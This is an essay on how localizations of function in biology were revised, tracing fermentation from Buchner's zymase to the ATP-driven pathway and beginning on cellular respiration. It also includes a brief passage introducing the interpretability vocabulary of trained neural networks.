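# Failed localizations in biology and neuroscience, and which of their revisions recur in trained neural networks

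## What it means to locate a function in a part

In biology and neuroscience, to localize a function is to assign something a whole system does to one of its parts. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex, and in 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Many localizations have been revised in a similar way. Scientists first credit one part with a whole activity, then find in later experiments that it performs only some of it. They add other parts to the account, and sometimes they also change their idea of what the activity is. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson traced this pattern through fermentation, cellular respiration, genetics and the mapping of mental functions onto the brain in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). The book became one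 of the founding works of the "new mechanism", a school in the philosophy of science that holds that explanation in the life sciences consists largely of describing mechanisms.

### Taking a refrigerator apart

A *phenomenon* is the activity of a system that an explanation sets out to explain, such as a refrigerator keeping food cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and what belongs to the mechanism depends on what matters to that phenomenon. A refrigerator's cooling mechanism therefore includes the coil on the back, outside the cabinet, but not the lamp inside with the food.

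*Decomposition* means dividing a system's activity into component operations, or its structure into component parts. Taking a refrigerator apart divides its structure into a compressor, a coil on the back, a narrow tube, a second coil inside the cabinet, and a thermostat. Dividing its activity takes some physics. A fluid circulates through the refrigerator. It is compressed as a vapour, which heats it; it releases heat into the room and becomes liquid; its pressure drops, which cools it; and it boils, absorbing heat from the food. *Localization* means assigning an operation to a particular part, such as compression to the compressor and the release of heat to the coil on the back.

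Different people can list a system's parts and its operations. In the early chapters of their book, beginning with *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson describe an analytic strategy of isolating the parts and finding out what each does, and a synthetic strategy of conjecturing which operations would produce the behaviour and then looking for parts that perform them. A localization assigns an operation to a part, which is a weaker claim than critics sometimes suppose. As the philosopher Petri Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, the part need not be one continuous region, it may serve other activities, and the operations need not be sequential.

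Locating a function in a part works only if the parts have jobs that make sense one at a time. The economist Herbert Simon called this condition *near-decomposability*. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within parts are stronger than interactions between them. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the rest, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. In a refrigerator, for example, the compressor's motor and piston push on each other many times a second, while the food affects the compressor only through slow changes in the returning vapour. An engineer can therefore learn most of what there is to know about the compressor by testing it on a bench.

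Simon had reasons for expecting nature to be built from stable units that combine into larger ones. The forces that hold matter together come in steps of very different strength: about 140 million electron volts for the particles in an atomic nucleus, about 5 electron volts for the bonds that make molecules, and about half an electron volt for the bonds that fold large molecules into shape. Each step leaves stable units for the next to combine. Simon also imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One must have every part in place before the watch holds together, so each interruption undoes all the work on that watch. The other builds stable subassemblies and loses only the one in hand. Simon argued that evolution should favour the second design for the same reason.

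Bechtel and Richardson grant that nearly decomposable systems may arise more easily, but they see nothing in the argument to keep them that way. Once parts belong to the same system, they can specialize and adapt to one another, which makes them less separable over time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with usable energy, descend from free-living organisms, but understanding how they work now requires taking the surrounding cell into account. So researchers have to find out whether a given system is nearly decomposable by trying to decompose it.

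### From one part to an integrated system

Scientists trying to locate a function usually begin with *direct localization*, which attributes the whole activity to one part. "The compressor keeps the food cold" is an example, and it seems well supported because milk spoils when the compressor stops. The claim is limited mainly because it explains so little. In Ylikoski's account, a successful direct localization identifies what produces the effect but not how, so scientists still have to explain how the compressor keeps the food cold.

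*Complex localization* divides the activity into operations done by several parts, usually in sequence. In the refrigerator, the compressor, outer coil, narrow tube and inner coil act in that order. Together they keep food cold, though no one would describe what any one of them does that way.

The chain is also a loop, because the vapour leaving the inner coil returns to the compressor. A pot of hot soup in the cabinet changes how every part works. A thermostat switches the compressor on and off according to the temperature, which the compressor itself affects. This is an *integrated system*, in which the parts have distinct operations but feedback or mutual dependence shapes what each does. In a complex localization, the organization of the system affects the result but not how each part behaves. Biochemists once credited fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase, then moved to a complex localization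 and later to an integrated system.

Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, presents the sequence as a common path rather than a law, and uses vision to show that the last stage is still a localization. Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen had mapped 32 visual regions in the macaque brain, with roughly 300 connections among them, about a third of all those possible. Most of these run in both directions. Recordings from single cells found different regions handling colour, shape and movement, although some researchers took such wiring as a sign that the brain works only as a whole. Dense connection alone therefore does not show whether a system has parts with distinct jobs.

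### Why start with a guess that is probably wrong

Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localization *heuristics*, a term they take from Simon's work on problem solving. A heuristic shortens a search without guaranteeing a right answer. People need heuristics because exhaustive search is impractical even for small problems. A chess game of 60 moves, with about 30 legal options at each, could unfold in roughly 10⁸⁸ ways. Scientists face a harder problem than chess players because they often don't know in advance what would count as a solution.

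An example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows why it can be useful to assume that parts interact weakly. To predict the genetic make-up of a population, one first has to describe its current state. Suppose the relevant genes sit at *n* places on the chromosomes, each with *a* variants. If the places are inherited independently, the description takes *n*(*a* − 1) numbers. If they are linked, so that whole combinations matter, it takes *aⁿ* − 1. For six places with five variants each, that is 24 numbers compared with 15,624. The assumption of independence may be false, but it makes a problem that few people could begin to solve manageable for a student.

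Bechtel and Richardson stress that heuristics fail systematically, in just those cases where the simplifying assumption does not hold. Their example is DENDRAL, an early computer program that identified molecules quickly because it considered only structures that the chemistry of organic molecules allows, and was useless for anything else. Decomposition and localization are heuristics that assume few operations and little interaction, so when they fail, we should expect them to yield too few parts and too little interaction between them.

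The crudest version is a good starting point because its failures are easier to learn from. Bechtel considers it a major virtue of a simple account that new evidence can readily expose its shortcomings and suggest how to revise it. Ylikoski argues that a complicated hypothesis can fail in so many ways that its failure teaches little. The crude claim that the compressor makes the cold is refuted when someone touches a running compressor and finds that it is hot, and the investigator then looks for where the heat goes. If a hypothesis with ten interacting parts predicted the wrong temperature, any of the ten could be at fault. But a simple claim teaches no more than a complicated one if nobody tests it or if its defenders patch it after every test.

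Another question is how long to keep trying to localize functions when attempts fail. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), the psychologist William Uttal bet that mental operations could not be broken into elementary ones with their own brain regions. Bechtel replied in *Decomposing the brain* (2002) that researchers will probably reach their goal by proposing and revising decompositions that are too simple and incorrect. This is also a bet, based on the approach's track record in biochemistry, cell biology and genetics. Ylikoski shares it, but concedes that success in those fields guarantees nothing for the study of cognition and that repeated failure would be a reason to worry. He doesn't say how many failures it would take, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

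Bechtel and Richardson use the term *choice points* for places in the development of an explanation where scientists' decisions lead to different models. An early one concerns where control over the phenomenon lies. A cellar stays cool because of the ground around it and a refrigerator because of something inside it, so a person who guessed wrong about either would study the wrong object. Later choices include whether to attribute the phenomenon to a single part or give up on mechanism altogether, whether to revise the explanation mainly from knowledge of the operations or of the parts, and whether to keep the original description of the phenomenon. The facts available at the time may not settle any of these choices, which is why able scientists with the same data have disagreed about them.

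### The wrong part, the wrong division, the wrong phenomenon

A localization can fail because it picks the wrong part, usually through a careless reading of *ablation*, the removal or silencing of a part to see what changes. If you cut the wire to a refrigerator's thermostat, the food may spoil, but the thermostat doesn't cool anything. Bechtel and Richardson repeat an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory, in which removing a certain resistor makes a radio hum, so one might conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress hum. Ablation shows what the rest of the system does without the part, and we still have to infer what the part does in the intact system. Stimulating a part can lead to the same mistake, because a part that can trigger an effect need not be the part that produces it.

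Ablation can also understate what a part did, because other parts may make up for its removal, which is called *compensation*. If one of two compressors in a supermarket cold store fails, the store may stay cold because the other runs longer, and a hasty investigator would conclude that the failed one had been doing nothing. Living systems constantly compensate in this way to hold their state steady against disturbance, which hides the contributions of their parts.

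Sometimes the search for parts goes well enough, but the activity has been *divided wrongly*. Suppose someone splits refrigeration into making cold, storing cold and spreading cold. The insulation may seem to store cold and a fan to spread it, but no part makes it. The chemist Justus Liebig made this kind of mistake in 1842, when he worked out a complete scheme of animal nutrition on the assumption that animals only break food down. The physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that they also build up substances they need, an operation that Liebig's scheme did not allow for.

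Divisions of function that seem obvious before anyone has studied the mechanism are especially risky. A programmer asked to keep a steam engine at constant speed would have the machine measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. James Watt's governor keeps the speed constant without comparing or calculating anything. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms, which swing outward as the spindle speeds up, and a linkage closes the steam valve as they rise. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder used the governor as a model for explaining the mind without dividing it into little agents with separate tasks. Bechtel answered that the spindle, arms and valve still do distinct jobs, and that only the programmer's list was wrong. Bechtel has the stronger argument, and I think most engineers would agree, since anyone who explains the governor goes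 through its parts.

It remains possible that no list is right for some systems. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Michael Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization, so philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism or admit counterexamples. Ylikoski replies to holism that nobody knows how to study a system with no separable parts. That is sound advice for a laboratory, but it gives no reason to believe that the brain has separable parts.

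The failure with the largest consequences is *the wrong description of the phenomenon*. A refrigerator moves heat from the cabinet into the kitchen, so the kitchen gets warmer if the door stays open. Someone who understands this stops looking for a part that makes cold and can see why the coil on the back is warm. *Redescribing the phenomenon* means changing the account of what needs explaining because of what researchers found out about the parts. Bechtel and Richardson call this "reconstituting the phenomena". Ylikoski cites a proposal of this sort about vision by Robert Cummins and colleagues. Researchers had thought the visual system's job was to build a conscious three-dimensional picture. The proposal is that most of its components instead run quick, separate loops from perception to action.

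The three kinds of failure overlap. Someone looking for the part that makes cold starts from a bad description, which leads to a bad division, and experiences both as a failure to find the part. In any real case, much of the work is telling which of the three has happened.

### The vocabulary of trained networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of *layers*. Each layer contains many *units*, also called neurons. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs. Language models also have *attention heads*, which use information from earlier words to help process the current one. Engineers choose the number of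 layers, units and heads but do not assign them tasks, so researchers have to investigate what each one does.

Single units often have no function that a person could name, so researchers also look for *features*, which are patterns of activity taken to represent something. A feature is often a direction across many units, meaning a particular combination of their activities. Ablation works much as it does in an animal. The researcher sets a unit, a head or a feature to zero, or to its average value, and observes the output. *Activation patching*, which has no close counterpart in the older biology, means copying a network's internal values from one run into another to see which of them change the output. If a model answers "Paris" to a question about France and "Rome" to one about Italy, and values copied from the Italian run make it answer "Rome" to the French question, those values carry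 information that distinguishes the two questions.

Several philosophers have proposed applying the strategies of decomposition and localization to such networks. Lena Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best investigated the way biologists investigate organisms. Marcin Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), develops the idea for networks that process images and text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, support this approach but warn against assuming that a network has only one correct decomposition.

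## Fermentation: from the living yeast cell to a cycle of enzymes

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Chemists had the outline of that reaction by 1789, when Antoine Lavoisier tallied the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen on each side. They then argued for a century about what carried it out. In the 1830s three investigators independently reported that yeast is alive. The chemist Justus Liebig helped publish a satire on them in which tiny animals swallowed sugar and excreted alcohol.

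Liebig also had a serious theory, which Harden (1914) recounts in *Alcoholic Fermentation*. Liebig took the ferment to be decaying matter that passed its instability on to the sugar. Nitric acid doesn't dissolve platinum, but it does dissolve platinum alloyed with silver, and he thought a decaying ferment made stable sugar break down in much the same way. On this view, yeast formed when air acted on the nitrogen-containing matter in plant juices.

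Louis Pasteur disputed that last claim. He grew yeast in a liquid containing only sugar, ammonium tartrate and mineral phosphate, so nothing in it could decay. He also weighed the products and found that only about 95 per cent of the sugar had become alcohol and carbon dioxide. The rest had become glycerol, succinic acid, cellulose and other substances, and the yeast had always taken something from the sugar for itself. Pasteur concluded in 1860 that fermentation never occurs without living cells. He said he had no idea what the chemical act consisted of, and he would neither accept nor reject the suggestion that yeast makes a digestive substance that acts on sugar.

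Liebig complained in 1870 that Pasteur's "physiological act" was itself what needed explaining. Although Liebig's own explanation was wrong, his complaint was fair, because Pasteur had established which system to study but had said nothing about its parts.

Moritz Traube, a Berlin wine merchant and private scientist, had proposed in 1858 that cells make definite chemical substances that do the fermenting, but nobody could extract one. In 1846 the chemist Lüdersdorff had ground a gram of yeast for an hour and got no gas from it. Pasteur tried grinding and freezing and failed too. Harden suspected that Pasteur had been unlucky in his yeast, because a later researcher could get no active extract from one Paris brewery's yeast, however he treated it. If Pasteur used such a yeast, that choice kept him from a discovery that was not made for more than thirty years.

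### Buchner's press juice

Eduard Buchner discovered cell-free fermentation in 1897, while he and his brother Hans were trying to extract the contents of yeast cells for medical use. The juice spoiled quickly, so he added sugar as a preservative, and the mixture began to bubble.

*Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* describes Buchner's method, which needed little more than a mortar and a hydraulic press. He mixed 1,000 grams of brewer's yeast with 1,000 grams of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock made of fossil algae, and ground the mixture until it turned moist. He added 100 grams of water, wrapped the paste in cloth and pressed it at 400 to 500 atmospheres, which gave 350 cubic centimetres of juice. Grinding and pressing the cake again gave another 150. When he mixed the clear yellow liquid with an equal volume of strong cane-sugar solution, it began to give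 off carbon dioxide within about an hour and continued for days. The juice fermented glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast doesn't ferment either. In two three-day runs he recovered 1.2 and 2.1 grams of alcohol, after subtracting the alcohol the yeast had carried over from the brewery.

Living yeast cells left in the juice could have caused the fermentation, so Buchner tested for this. He saturated the mixture with chloroform, and it still fermented. He passed the juice through a filter fine enough to hold back yeast, and it fermented after a day's delay. A microscope showed clotted protein and no organisms. He also spread one-cubic-centimetre samples on six gelatin plates. Two stayed sterile, one grew 11 colonies and three grew between 50 and 100, which he judged far too few to account for the gas. Summaries make this result sound cleaner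 than it was, but the speed with which the gas appeared supports his conclusion. A later trial by other workers also supports it, since ten times the usual number of stray cells produced no visible fermentation in strong sugar solution.

Buchner concluded that the agent was a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", and named it zymase. Heating the juice to between 40 and 50 °C clotted its protein and destroyed most or all of its activity, which gave some reason to think that a protein was involved, but no reason to think that there was only one. He had filtered, heated and poisoned the juice as a whole, and the results would have been the same with one enzyme or a dozen. He had shown that the activity belonged to the soluble contents of the cell, then credited all of it to a single part of those contents. This was a direct localization, and he seems to have been a little uneasy about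 it. The known enzymes did simple jobs, mostly splitting molecules by adding water, and he remarked that breaking sugar down to alcohol and carbon dioxide was a much more complicated reaction.

### The objection that there were many enzymes

Some chemists, including Neumeister and Wroblewski, argued almost at once that numerous enzymes in the cell, not just one, contribute to fermentation (Bechtel, *Building Interlevel Theories*). But they also proposed that these enzymes were bound together in complex structures, an idea from an older tradition that credited protoplasm, the living matter of the cell, with special powers. Buchner and his allies had just broken with that tradition, and they rejected both ideas together.

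There was good evidence that living protoplasm in the yeast juice was not causing fermentation. Buchner (1907) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, that toluene stops live yeast from acting on sugar but leaves the juice working, although protoplasm outside the cell should be more vulnerable than whole cells. The juice still caused fermentation after he dried it to a powder and dissolved it again. Yeast killed with acetone couldn't grow at all but still fermented vigorously, so any living protoplasm that survived these treatments would have to be unlike any known living thing.

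None of these experiments tested how many enzymes there were. Neumeister and Wroblewski were right that fermentation involved more than one agent, and their critics had no separate argument against that claim, though the two were wrong, or at least unsupported, in tying fermentation to life. Other factors also shaped the reception of zymase, which the historian Robert Kohler has studied, but the evidence then available could not have shown that a single enzyme was responsible.

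### Coenzyme and phosphate

Arthur Harden and William Young, working in London, were looking for something else when they found that fermentation needed more than a single enzyme. Yeast juice loses its power to ferment within days, and Buchner blamed a digestive enzyme in it that attacked the zymase. Harden found that blood serum slowed the digestion and increased the sugar fermented by 60 to 80 per cent. Looking for another way to get this effect, he and Young added boiled yeast juice, in which the heat should have destroyed the enzymes. It doubled the carbon dioxide produced. They eventually traced most of the gain to two things in the boiled juice that had little to do with digestion.

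One component that yeast juice needs to ferment glucose is a small, heat-stable substance. Harden and Young (1906), in *The alcoholic ferment of yeast-juice. Part II*, forced fresh juice through a film of gelatin at 50 atmospheres, which held back the large molecules and let the small ones through. Neither portion fermented glucose alone, but together they fermented it almost as well as the original juice. In one trial, a gram of the washed and dried residue produced no gas from sugar by itself, but 364 cubic centimetres when they added boiled juice. Phosphate alone did not restore its activity. They called the substance that passed through the film the coenzyme, and concluded that it probably sits beside zymase in the living cell. Twenty years later, Kluyver and Struyk (1927), in *The so-called co-enzyme of alcoholic fermentation*, could still describe it mainly by this experiment and by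 its ability to survive heating to 100 °C.

The other was phosphate. Wroblewski and Buchner had both noticed that phosphate increased the total fermentation, which Buchner thought was because it was alkaline. They had measured the gas after many hours, whereas Harden and Young measured it every few minutes and saw a burst. In one experiment Harden describes, juice with plenty of glucose gave a steady 1.4 cubic centimetres of carbon dioxide every five minutes. With added phosphate, the rate climbed to about 9.5, then fell back to 1.4 within about an hour. A second dose of phosphate produced a second burst.

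The extra gas followed a strict rule: one molecule of carbon dioxide, and one of alcohol, for each molecule of phosphate added. For the phosphate in a parallel set of trials the rule predicted 32.6 cubic centimetres, and they measured 34.4 with glucose, 34.0 with mannose and 32.6 with fructose. The added phosphate had meanwhile disappeared from the liquid as a free salt. It had joined with sugar to form *hexosediphosphate*, a six-carbon sugar carrying two phosphate groups. Harden and Young wrote the reaction, in words, as

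2 sugar + 2 phosphate → 2 carbon dioxide + 2 alcohol + 2 water + 1 hexosediphosphate.

Half the sugar fermented, and the other half bound the phosphate. An enzyme in the juice then slowly split the phosphate off, which limited the rate of fermentation. Repeatedly adding phosphate kept the rate at five times normal for an hour and a quarter.

By his Nobel lecture, Buchner no longer believed that zymase was a single enzyme. He proposed two enzymes, one turning sugar into lactic acid and another splitting lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide. He also accepted the coenzyme, and told his audience that "every step we take at present leads to fresh complications." He had tested boiled juice years earlier, and thought he had missed the coenzyme because his Munich yeast contained so much of it that adding more made little difference.

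### A rule for recognizing intermediates

If fermentation takes several steps, there must be *intermediates*, substances that one step makes and the next uses up. In 1906 Arthur Slator proposed a way to tell them from by-products. No intermediate piles up while sugar ferments, so yeast must use up each one at least as fast as it forms. A true intermediate, given to yeast, should therefore ferment at least as quickly as sugar.

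Slator's argument against lactic acid succeeded. Buchner and his colleague Jakob Meisenheimer confirmed in careful experiments with pure cultures that living yeast doesn't ferment lactic acid at all, and they accepted that this counted decisively against their own theory.

The same rule led Harden and Young to the wrong answer. Hexosediphosphate fermented very slowly in their juice, and living yeast did not ferment it at all. They concluded that it could not lie on the main path and suggested in 1908 that phosphate joined one sugar molecule and somehow made another unstable enough to break. When Iwanoff and then Lebedeff proposed that a phosphate compound was the intermediate from which all the alcohol came, Harden had a strong objection. Fermentation slows sharply just when hexosediphosphate is most plentiful, which is when their theory implies it should be fastest.

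That argument would be very hard to answer in a simple chain. But it assumes that the added substance reaches the enzymes, which a cell membrane can prevent, and that the enzymes need nothing else that is in short supply. Bechtel calls the rule entirely reasonable, and says it misled people because the process was more than a linear sequence of reactions.

In 1913 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a complete path from sugar to alcohol built around methylglyoxal, a three-carbon compound without phosphate. In their scheme, sugar splits into two molecules of methylglyoxal. One gains hydrogen and becomes glycerol, while the other is oxidized to pyruvic acid. The enzyme carboxylase, which Neuberg had found in yeast, then removes carbon dioxide from the pyruvic acid, leaving acetaldehyde. From then on, acetaldehyde becomes alcohol by taking up the hydrogen from each new methylglyoxal that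 is oxidized to pyruvic acid.

Methylglyoxal failed Slator's test. Two groups gave it to yeast, and Buchner and Meisenheimer added it to yeast juice, but nobody saw it ferment. Defenders of the scheme replied that a substance added from outside might behave differently from the same substance made inside the cell. That may well be true, but the same argument would have applied to hexosediphosphate, and nobody used it to reinstate that compound.

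The scheme's attractions partly explain the double standard. It accounted for every atom, balanced each oxidation with a reduction, and resembled what alkalis do to sugar in a flask. Its later half was also correct, since yeast does make pyruvic acid, split it with carboxylase and turn acetaldehyde into alcohol. Harden wrote in 1914 that he was still waiting for proof that methylglyoxal ferments, but the scheme remained the standard account for about twenty years.

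### The answer from muscle

The solution came from people studying muscle, which breaks sugar down to lactic acid by nearly the same reactions. In 1912 Gustav Embden, in Germany, found that juice pressed from muscle produced lactic acid, but that adding glucose didn't produce any more. He guessed that the acid came from an unknown precursor. Working muscle was known to release phosphoric acid, and his juice produced equal numbers of lactic and phosphoric acid molecules, so he suspected that the precursor contained phosphate. In 1914 he added Harden and Young's hexosediphosphate to the juice, and the lactic acid increased.

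Embden was right about the phosphate, but partly for the wrong reason. Biochemists later learned that the phosphate working muscle releases comes mostly from other compounds. Still, his idea kept him studying phosphate compounds while most of his colleagues were studying methylglyoxal.

Otto Meyerhof came closest to agreeing with him, but still felt bound by Slator's rule, which was false. In 1930 he therefore proposed that a special "active" sugar phosphate was the real intermediate and that hexosediphosphate was a "stabilization stage" outside the main pathway. He admitted he could give this no chemical meaning.

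Embden dropped the constraint in 1933. In his scheme, hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon sugars, each with a phosphate. One is oxidized to phosphoglyceric acid as the other takes up the hydrogen, and the phosphoglyceric acid is then converted to pyruvic acid and finally lactic acid. Others had already found the main pieces of evidence. In 1930 Ragnar Nilsson had identified phosphoglyceric acid but taken it for a side product, and Fritz Lipmann and Karl Lohmann had made a phosphate compound from hexosediphosphate that was hard to break down, without identifying it. Embden arranged these results into a pathway. He died soon afterwards, before many of the details had been tested.

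Meyerhof and Lohmann explained what the phosphate was for. In 1929 Lohmann, and independently Fiske and Subbarow, had isolated adenosine triphosphate, or ATP. This compound gives off a good deal of heat when it loses a phosphate group. Meanwhile the Danish physiologist Einar Lundsgaard poisoned muscles with iodoacetate and found that they still contracted, using up another phosphate compound but making no lactic acid. So lactic acid formation could not be the immediate source of the muscle's energy. Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed in 1932 that breaking down sugar rebuilds ATP, and that phosphate groups carry energy from one reaction to the next. They had also found ATP in Harden and Young's coenzyme, which was therefore not a single substance either. Its other main component was NAD, a molecule that picks up hydrogen in one reaction and releases it in another.

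In 1937 Dorothy Needham, in Cambridge, noticed that muscle extract made more of the energy-carrying phosphate than the one known ATP-forming step could supply, and gave off less heat than expected. She proposed that the oxidation of the three-carbon sugar also produces ATP, and confirmed it with Pillai the same year. By 1939 Negelein and Brömel had worked out how the oxidation does this. Without this step, a cell starting from glucose would make two ATP and use two, for no net gain.

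For one molecule of glucose fermented by yeast, the finished path looks like this:

| Step | ATP | NAD |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose takes two phosphates from ATP and becomes hexosediphosphate | −2 | |
| Hexosediphosphate splits into two three-carbon sugar phosphates | | |
| These give up hydrogen and each takes up a free phosphate | | 2 NAD → 2 NADH |
| The products pass one phosphate each to ADP, which is ATP with one phosphate fewer | +2 | |
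| After some rearrangement they pass on their remaining phosphate, leaving two pyruvic acids | +2 | |
| Pyruvic acid loses carbon dioxide, and the acetaldehyde takes up hydrogen to become alcohol | | 2 NADH → 2 NAD |

The discovery of ATP also changed how researchers described the pathway's function. Bechtel points out in *Biological Mechanisms* that they had long seen metabolism as a way of generating heat, and came to see it as a way of storing the energy of food in a substance that other processes can use. Alcohol and lactic acid, which had given the phenomenon its name, turned out to be by-products formed when a cell has to get rid of hydrogen.

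### Why the ATP budget stalls an extract

In fermentation, unlike in a simple chain, the failure of a late enzyme affects the earlier ones, because two late products are needed earlier in the path. The last reaction regenerates the NAD that the middle of the path requires, so yeast that could not make alcohol would soon be unable to oxidize sugar. The first reactions use ATP that only the later ones produce. Biologists draw the path as a line from glucose to alcohol, with ATP and NAD entering and leaving at the side, so the drawing does not show either loop. Feedback through ATP and NAD determines how fast each enzyme can work, which makes the path an integrated system.

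The ATP loop explains Harden and Young's burst. Suppose that in some period an extract turns *s* molecules of glucose into hexosediphosphate, and carries *f* molecules of hexosediphosphate all the way to alcohol. Let *w* be the ATP that goes on anything else. An extract contains only a little ATP, so over any length of time it must make about as much as it spends:

4*f* = 2*s* + *w*

Hexosediphosphate accumulates by *s* − *f*, the amount made minus the amount used. Solving the budget for *s* and substituting gives

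*s* − *f* = *f* − *w*/2

In a living cell *w* is large, because growth, transport and repair all use ATP. When they use two ATP for each glucose fermented, *w* = 2*f* and no hexosediphosphate accumulates. Press juice does not grow, and it has few of the other processes that use ATP. In the extreme case *w* = 0, the four ATP made from one sugar can only be used to prepare two more, so one hexosediphosphate accumulates for every glucose that ferments, and the accumulation equals *f*.

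Each fermented glucose takes up two free phosphates and releases two molecules of carbon dioxide, a ratio of one to one, and two phosphates end up trapped in hexosediphosphate. Harden and Young obtained this equation by measuring gas, more than twenty years before anyone knew what ATP did.

This also explains the stall. Once the free phosphate is used up, the three-carbon sugars can't be oxidized, so the extract makes no more ATP and can't prepare more glucose. The accumulated hexosediphosphate can't be broken down further until something releases phosphate. This answers Harden's argument against Lebedeff, because fermentation slows when hexosediphosphate peaks as a result of the phosphate being bound in it. A true intermediate can ferment slowly if something it needs is bound elsewhere in the system.

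Bechtel attributes the slow fermentation of hexosediphosphate to the loss of crucial enzymes when the juice was made. The budget suggests that the most important of these are the enzymes that use ATP and so return its phosphate. Harden reached a similar conclusion without knowing of ATP. He noticed that juice well supplied with phosphate ferments at 30 to 50 per cent of the rate of living yeast, so most of the machinery had survived, and he inferred that living cells must be much better at freeing phosphate. He supposed that they did it by splitting hexosediphosphate. That would release the phosphate but waste the ATP used to make the compound, and the cell would gain nothing from its sugar.

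### Whether isolated enzymes predict the pathway

The budget uses only what each reaction consumes and produces. These facts are the same in a cell and in a test tube, so in this case at least, studying the parts separately was enough to explain something surprising about the whole. But the budget gives only proportions. Working out how fast the reactions go requires knowing how each enzyme responds to the substances around it.

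Living yeast can fail to grow simply because some steps of fermentation run too fast for the others. Bechtel cites work by Bas Teusink and colleagues (1998) on a mutant yeast. In normal yeast, the first sugar phosphate leads to the production of trehalose 6-phosphate, which slows the enzyme that prepares glucose. The mutant lacks this brake. Given plenty of glucose, and with the rest of the path intact, it keeps using ATP to prepare glucose until the ATP runs out, sugar phosphates accumulate, and the yeast fails to grow. In the terms above, *s* outruns *f*. The cell has all the enzymes of fermentation and stalls much as an extract does, although the cause is different. Nobody would have predicted this from the path as biochemists usually draw it, because the brake is not one of its steps.

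Bechtel gives a reason to doubt that a biochemist could describe fermentation in a living cell by purifying every enzyme, measuring how its rate depends on the concentrations of the substances it meets, and combining the results in a set of equations. An enzyme's rate depends on its substrates, its products and other molecules that speed or slow it, and purification changes all of these. Often researchers learn what the surroundings contributed only by noticing that the enzyme behaves differently without them.

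In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, White (2016) argues that feedback and nonlinear responses, which Bechtel and Richardson treat as the main threats to studying a pathway in pieces, are less of a threat than they claim. Feedback does no harm if each enzyme obeys the same law in the pathway as it does alone, because one can then combine the laws to calculate what the loop will do. White calls this condition *causal law modularity*. On this view, it is a better test for a pathway than Simon's near-decomposability, which concerns how strongly parts interact and is the wrong test.

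The ATP budget supports White's view of feedback. The loop makes the extract behave in a way that no single enzyme does, yet the behaviour follows from the list of reactions with a few lines of algebra. But the laws that enzymes follow are highly sensitive to context, so White judges that biochemists may often be unjustified in explaining a pathway from its isolated parts. White also holds that no one has yet established a case of true emergence, in which an enzyme in a pathway follows a law that it never follows alone.

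A model built from isolated enzymes can therefore give the wrong speed for two reasons. An enzyme may behave differently in the cell, or the model may leave out something the cell contains. Harden left out the processes that use ATP, and the usual diagram leaves out the brake on glucose. In both cases, adding the missing reaction explained the result without changing what biochemists believed about the enzymes they had already found.

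## Cellular respiration: two rival enzymes and the chain that joined them

Without oxygen, yeast makes alcohol because it has no other way to dispose of the hydrogen it takes from sugar. With oxygen, yeast and most animal cells can burn sugar completely to carbon dioxide and water, a process called cellular respiration, and get about fifteen times as much ATP from it. Sugar is stable enough to stand in air for years, so biochemists wanted to know how a cell burns it at body temperature.

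The German biochemist Otto Warburg (1931) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration*, that Liebig credited the burning of food to the iron in blood and believed that nothing else in the body contained iron, though all cells do. Later chemists looked instead for enzymes that make either the food or the oxygen more reactive. Heinrich Wieland, in Munich, thought that enzymes act on the food and loosen its hydrogen, while Warburg, in Berlin, thought that an enzyme acts on the oxygen. Each found good evidence for his own step and took it to be the essence of respiration.

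### Wieland's oxidation without oxygen

Wieland reasoned that if cells could oxidize something with no oxygen present, then activating oxygen could not be the essential step. In a retrospective printed in Witkop's *Remembering Heinrich Wieland (1877-1957)*, Wieland describes his 1912 experiment. He gave alcohol to acetic acid bacteria, which normally use oxygen to turn it into vinegar. He excluded all oxygen and added methylene blue, a dye that becomes colourless when it takes up hydrogen. The bacteria made acetic acid, and the dye lost its colour as they did.

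The atoms balance without any oxygen gas:

C₂H₆O (alcohol) + H₂O → C₂H₄O₂ (acetic acid) + 4 H

Acetic acid has one more oxygen atom than alcohol, but water can supply it. The cell only has to remove four hydrogen atoms, and two molecules of methylene blue can take them.

The Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg made this into a simple test for animal tissue. He mixed a tissue extract, a possible food and the dye in a tube without air, and watched for the colour to fade. Without a catalyst from the tissue, the dye kept its colour. The enzymes responsible, called dehydrogenases, also work in reverse. One of them removes hydrogen from succinic acid, turning it into fumaric acid. Mixing the same enzyme with fumaric acid and colourless dye turns the dye blue again.

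These experiments showed that enzymes can remove hydrogen from food without oxygen. Wieland also believed that in a living cell oxygen simply picks up the loosened hydrogen, as the dye does. His experiment could not test this, because he had left the oxygen out. Hans Krebs, a former student of Warburg's, wrote to Witkop that Warburg mainly criticized the use of acceptors such as methylene blue, which cells don't contain. That was a good objection, since a substance that takes up hydrogen easily is a poor guide to what oxygen can do unaided.

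### Warburg's enzyme that nobody could see

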